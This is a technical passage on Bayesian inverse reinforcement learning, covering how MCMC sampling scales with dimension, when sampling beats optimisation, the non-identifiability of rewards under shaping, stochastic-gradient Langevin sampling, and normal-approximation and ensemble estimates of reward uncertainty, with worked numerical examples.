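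The posterior's width was more useful for spotting unusual text. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant marker words to some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. Ranking responses by the variance of their reward put a marked response above an unmarked one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 70 per cent for the mean reward and 55 to 58 per cent for the toxicity classifier. The variance had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance of a response's features from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, since the variance of a linear reward is Σσᵢ²φᵢ², which grows as the features φᵢ move away from their average of zero. The distance alone might therefore detect the markers just as well, without any posterior over rewards.

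## Whether averaging over rewards is harder in principle

For some reward posteriors, maxima are easy to find and integrals are hard to compute, but this is not a general rule. It is a common explanation of why maximum likelihood scaled first. Bajgar and colleagues, for instance, write that MCMC scales poorly to higher dimensions. AVRIL and QVIRL also fit this explanation, since they made Bayesian IRL faster by replacing sampling with optimisation. However, maximum-likelihood methods with neural rewards aren't guaranteed to find the maximum, so part of their advantage comes from attempting an easier task.

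### How sampling slows down with dimension

The clearest results about dimension are for a chain that has already reached an idealised posterior and uses the best step size, ε. This posterior has d independent unknowns with the same smooth distribution. Each unknown adds a small random error to the log of the acceptance ratio, so the total error grows with √d. To keep accepting moves, the sampler has to take smaller steps as d grows.

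A random walk has an error per unknown proportional to ε and takes about 1/ε² steps to cross the posterior, so the number of steps grows linearly with d, as with PolicyWalk. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm adds a move up the gradient to each random step. This reduces the error to order ε³, and the number of steps then grows only with the cube root of d. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has an error of order ε², but it needs only about 1/ε steps because it keeps moving in a consistent direction. Its number of steps grows with the fourth root of d.

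The table applies these rules to the 22 weights of the taxi study and to the smallest and largest rewards in the Google Maps study. Each entry is the number of steps per independent draw, relative to a problem with one unknown.

| Sampler | 22 weights | 3,900 weights | 360 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 22 | 3,900 | 360 million |
| Langevin | 2.8 | 16 | 711 |
| Hamiltonian | 2.2 | 7.9 | 138 |

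Dimension alone would therefore not rule out Hamiltonian sampling, even for Google's largest reward. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle, since each step needs a gradient over all 110 million trips. Real posteriors are also harder to sample than the idealised one, because their unknowns are correlated and some are much more uncertain than others.

### When the common explanation holds

*Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares finding the peak of a posterior with sampling from it. Let U be the negative log posterior, so the posterior peaks where U is lowest. Suppose the curvature of U is between m > 0 and L in every direction, and let κ = L/m. Gradient descent then needs about κ ln(1/ε) steps, where ε is now the allowed error, regardless of the number of unknowns, d. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm, gradient descent with added noise and no accept-or-reject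 step, needs about κ²d/ε² steps.

Maximum entropy IRL belongs to this convex class when the reward is linear, the transitions are deterministic and the prior is Gaussian. In the application to Pittsburgh's road network, finding the peak of the posterior was easier than sampling from it.

The result changes when U is convex only outside a ball of radius R and can have any number of dips inside it. The curvature must still never exceed L in size. For this class, Ma and colleagues prove that the number of Langevin steps grows polynomially with d, provided that LR² grows no faster than the logarithm of d. But any algorithm that explores U by computing its value and derivatives at chosen points needs, in the worst case, on the order of

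(LR²/ε)^(d/2)

steps to get within ε of the minimum. With 100 unknowns and LR² equal to 4ε, that is about 10³⁰.

The proof of the lower bound places the minimum in one of exponentially many small balls, and an optimiser has to find the right one. A sampler is faster because it can usually ignore that ball, since a narrow dip of limited depth contains very little probability. Ma and colleagues show that if we sharpen the distribution until its samples lie near the minimum, their bound on the sampler's running time also becomes exponential.

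They also tested the two approaches on a Gaussian mixture model, which treats data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Expectation maximisation, a standard optimiser for such models, took too many steps for them to measure its convergence time when the data had 10 or more dimensions. The Langevin sampler converged within 1,500 gradient evaluations in 32 dimensions.

The sampler's bound contains a factor of exp(32LR²), which is about 8 × 10¹³ when LR² is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee a practical running time. The comparison also reverses if the non-convex region is so large that R is at least d.

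### Whether reward posteriors belong to that class

Many reward posteriors fall outside the class, even with a Gaussian prior. Suppose a maximum causal entropy demonstrator can either stop for a reward of 0 or gamble. Half the time, the gamble ends the episode with no reward, and otherwise it leads to a room with two exits, whose rewards x and y have standard normal priors. The demonstrator gambles five times and never reaches the room.

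A high value of either x or y would explain the gambling, so U curves downwards as x and y move apart from equal values. Where both rewards are very low, each failed gamble contributes a curvature of nearly −1/4 in that direction, while the prior contributes 1. Five gambles therefore make the total curvature negative. It stays negative as both rewards fall further, so no ball contains the whole non-convex region.

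The Boltzmann likelihood also violates the smoothness condition, because optimal Q-values have kinks where two actions tie. Neural rewards violate it because the curvature has no upper limit. If a reward is the product of two weights, as happens across successive layers, the curvature with respect to one weight grows with the square of the other.

So the theorem shows that non-convexity can hinder optimisation more than sampling, and neural rewards are certainly non-convex. But it doesn't show that sampling is faster than optimisation for IRL.

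Neural maximum-likelihood methods avoid exponential running time because they look only for a point where the gradient is close to zero. Ma and colleagues note that this takes about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, regardless of dimension. The ML-IRL convergence theorem guarantees only such a point for neural rewards. The usual comparison is therefore between finding one local optimum and averaging over the whole posterior. A Bayesian method could also pursue an easier goal by exploring only the region around one peak.

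### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Averaging has a second difficulty, which remains even when the posterior has a single peak. Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour in a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v of the state. Then

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

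is a reward whose optimal soft policy is π and whose soft value function is v. The policy provides no information about v.

This leaves one free dimension per state. An MDP with 64 states and four actions has 256 rewards, but a policy has only 192 independent probabilities, because those in each state sum to one. Even a perfectly known policy therefore leaves 64 dimensions of the reward undetermined. Changing the reward along these dimensions is reward shaping (or potential shaping), which adversarial IRL tried to separate out.

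*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if rewards depend only on the state and action, two reward functions give a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator the same policy only when they differ by shaping. If rewards can also depend on the next state, the policy is also unaffected by any change that preserves each action's expected reward in each state. Recorded trajectories also don't determine the rewards of unreachable transitions.

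A similar problem arises when a finite dataset leaves out states that the demonstrator could have reached. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator would eventually take the dangerous shortcut from the earlier example, but the probability is about 10⁻²² per attempt, so nobody will ever record it.

A learner can't infer the scale of the reward from a perfectly optimal demonstrator, but it can from a Boltzmann-rational one, which makes fewer mistakes when rewards are larger. To do so, the learner has to know the rationality coefficient β, because only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour.

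These ambiguities matter mainly when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes produces the same behaviour as +10 for the first and −10 for the second. If the probability of the first state rises to 90 per cent, the action's expected reward is still 0 under the first reward function but 8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the next state, the ambiguity allows any expected reward wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

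Different kinds of data can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine it up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result for demonstrators in different environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments also remove the shaping ambiguity if the fragments can be of any length.

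### A flat line in the two-action example

The ten-trial example in the first section had one unknown, the difference d between the rewards of A and B. If both rewards are unknown instead, each with a standard normal prior, the likelihood still depends only on d, so it stays the same when both rewards rise or fall by the same amount.

A gradient search on the likelihood raises the reward of A and lowers the reward of B by the same amount, so their average never changes. If the demonstrator chose A in 80 per cent of trials, a search that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.69, −0.69), and one that starts at (5, 5) ends at (5.69, 4.31). Both results are maximum-likelihood estimates, and which one the search returns depends only on where it starts.

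A sampler has to cover as much of the line as the prior allows, and more demonstrations don't shorten it. If A is always chosen 80 per cent of the time, the curvature at the peak gives d a standard deviation of 0.65 after 10 trials, 0.24 after 100 and 0.08 after 1,000. The average of the two rewards keeps its prior standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation of A's own reward therefore falls from 1 to 0.78, 0.72 and then 0.71, and more data can't reduce it below that.

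More data even slows down a random walk. After 1,000 trials, the posterior is about 18 times as long as it is wide, so a walk with steps as large as the width needs about 320 steps to drift the posterior's length, compared with about five after 10 trials.

But covering a flat direction isn't necessarily hard. The data don't constrain the average, so a program can draw it straight from the prior and use MCMC only for d. Cao and colleagues' formula allows something similar in a small MDP with known transitions. Once the policy is fixed, the matching rewards are linear in v. If the prior on rewards is Gaussian, the distribution over v given the policy is Gaussian too, and sampling from it takes only linear algebra. The difficulty comes mostly from not separating the flat directions from the rest.

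### Why the large-sample approximation fails

Statisticians often avoid sampling by relying on a large-sample result. With enough data, the posterior usually approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the prior stops mattering. The covariance of that distribution is the inverse of the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves. For the two rewards, n trials give

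n p(1 − p) × [1, −1; −1, 1],

where p is the probability of choosing A and the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix has no inverse, because the likelihood doesn't curve at all along the flat line. The prior never stops mattering there.

The fast error rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for min-max IRL doesn't cover that direction either, because their measure would include only the error in d here.

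Adding the curvature of a Gaussian prior makes the matrix invertible. This gives the Laplace approximation described earlier, which works well in this example because the flat direction is a straight line and the prior along it is Gaussian.

A normal approximation works badly when the flat set, the set of parameter values that fit the data equally well, is curved. Suppose β is also unknown. The data then determine only the product βd, at about 1.39, so the flat set is a curve. A normal approximation centred at β = d = 1.18 extends along the tangent to that curve. Moving along the tangent until β has risen by 1 and d has fallen by 1 gives β = 2.18 and d = 0.18, where the predicted frequency of A is 60 per cent. A thousand trials with A at 80 per cent would rule out those values. Neural rewards have curved flat sets like this whenever different weights produce the same reward function.

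### Gradient steps with added noise

Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling tries to combine the speed of a gradient search with the coverage of a sampler. It repeats the update

θ ← θ + (ε/2) ∇ ln p(θ | D) + √ε z,

where ε is again a step size and z is a fresh standard normal number for each parameter. The gradient can come from a small batch of demonstrations. There is no accept-or-reject step, so the sampler doesn't need the probability of the whole dataset or, in doubly intractable models, a ratio of normalising terms.

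Estimating the gradient from a batch of trials biases the samples by an amount that depends on the step size ε. In the original ten-trial example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.57. If each step uses one randomly chosen trial and multiplies its gradient by ten, the samples have a standard deviation of about 0.70 with ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.01 this falls to 0.59, but the chain needs about ten times as many steps. The bias shrinks with ε because the variance of the batch noise is proportional to ε², while the variance of the noise added deliberately is proportional to ε.

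*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) used this sampler for IRL with several agents. Each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards. An agent with a negative level wants to harm the others. Watching the same agent in different groups helps to separate its intrinsic reward from its altruism, much as watching a demonstrator in different environments helps to identify its reward.

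Their direct method computes an equilibrium for every reward it visits, which means solving the forward problem for all the agents together. Their preferred method samples policies that could have produced the demonstrations, then samples rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. For each policy and reward, it computes the policy's Q-values and checks how far the policy is from the soft choice probabilities that those values imply. This requires evaluating a policy but not finding an optimal one.

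The main test used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents took turns in groups of three, which gives 10,240 unknown intrinsic rewards and four altruism levels. The preferred method took 384 seconds, and the direct method took 6,200. Two existing point-estimate methods took 312 and 2,917 seconds. ValueWalk took hours to sample networks with fewer than 1,000 weights, but the problems and hardware differ too much for a direct comparison.

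On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the preferred method's error in estimating the altruism levels was 0.024, compared with 0.855 and 3.313 for the point-estimate methods. Much of that advantage came from using data on more groups, since the point-estimate methods were given only one. With one group, the preferred method's error rose to 0.352, while the direct method's error was only 0.059.

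These errors show that the samples were centred in roughly the right place, but not whether they had the right spread. There is reason to doubt the spread because, at each step, the published algorithm picks one sampled policy at random and follows the gradient for that policy. With small steps, this averages the log-probabilities of a reward across policies, whereas the stated posterior averages the probabilities. Suppose two equally plausible policies imply rewards of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The stated posterior has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 1.1, but the algorithm would produce a single peak at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

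Villin and Dimitrakakis give no convergence proof. They argue that a Gaussian prior makes the posterior log-concave and so easy to sample, but the gambling example shows that this depends on how strong the prior is relative to the data. When they made the prior nearly uniform, their estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. Either the sampler failed to cover a very wide posterior or the data left the rewards too uncertain to estimate any better, and we can't tell which from the errors alone.

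### Normal approximations and ensembles

For a linear reward and the maximum entropy model, a normal approximation to the posterior needs little beyond the maximum-likelihood fit. The curvature of the negative log-likelihood is the number of demonstrations times the covariance of the feature counts. Routes sampled under the fitted reward give an estimate of that covariance. The covariance matrix has 484 entries for the 22 taxi weights and about 15 million for Google's linear reward, which is still manageable. For 360 million edge parameters, it would have about 10¹⁷ entries.

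For large models, researchers therefore often keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which treats the weights as independent and discards the flat directions. After 1,000 trials of the two-action example, the diagonal version gives A's reward a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.71.

An ensemble fits several point estimates, so it doesn't need the matrix. The meaning of their spread depends on what is varied between fits. In the table, the different starting points come from the prior, and resampling means drawing 1,000 trials with replacement from the original set. Every fit maximises the likelihood without a penalty.

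| Method, after 1,000 trials | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Normal approximation, full matrix | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Normal approximation, diagonal only | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble, different starting points | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ensemble, resampled trials | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ensemble, both | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Different starting points capture the uncertainty that no amount of data can remove, and resampling captures the uncertainty due to limited data. Using both reproduces the posterior widths here, but resampling is unreliable for small datasets. With 10 trials, about one resample in nine contains no choice of B, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

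With neural rewards, the random starting weights imply a distribution over reward functions that nobody chose as a prior, and training can move a network along directions in which the likelihood is flat. Separately trained networks can also settle at different local optima, so an ensemble may include reward functions that a normal approximation around one peak would miss. But the number of networks near each peak need not be proportional to the posterior probability there.

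A penalty on large weights can also remove the spread that different starting points provide. In the two-action example, every penalised fit ends at the same MAP estimate, wherever it starts. Ten fits of Google's largest reward would take about 14 GPU-years, which a large company could afford, but the penalty would pull the parameter of a road with hardly any relevant trips towards zero in all ten. The ensemble would then show the least uncertainty where it had the least data. Pulling each fit towards its own random draw from the prior, instead of towards zero, would preserve the uncertainty about such roads with the same amount of computation.
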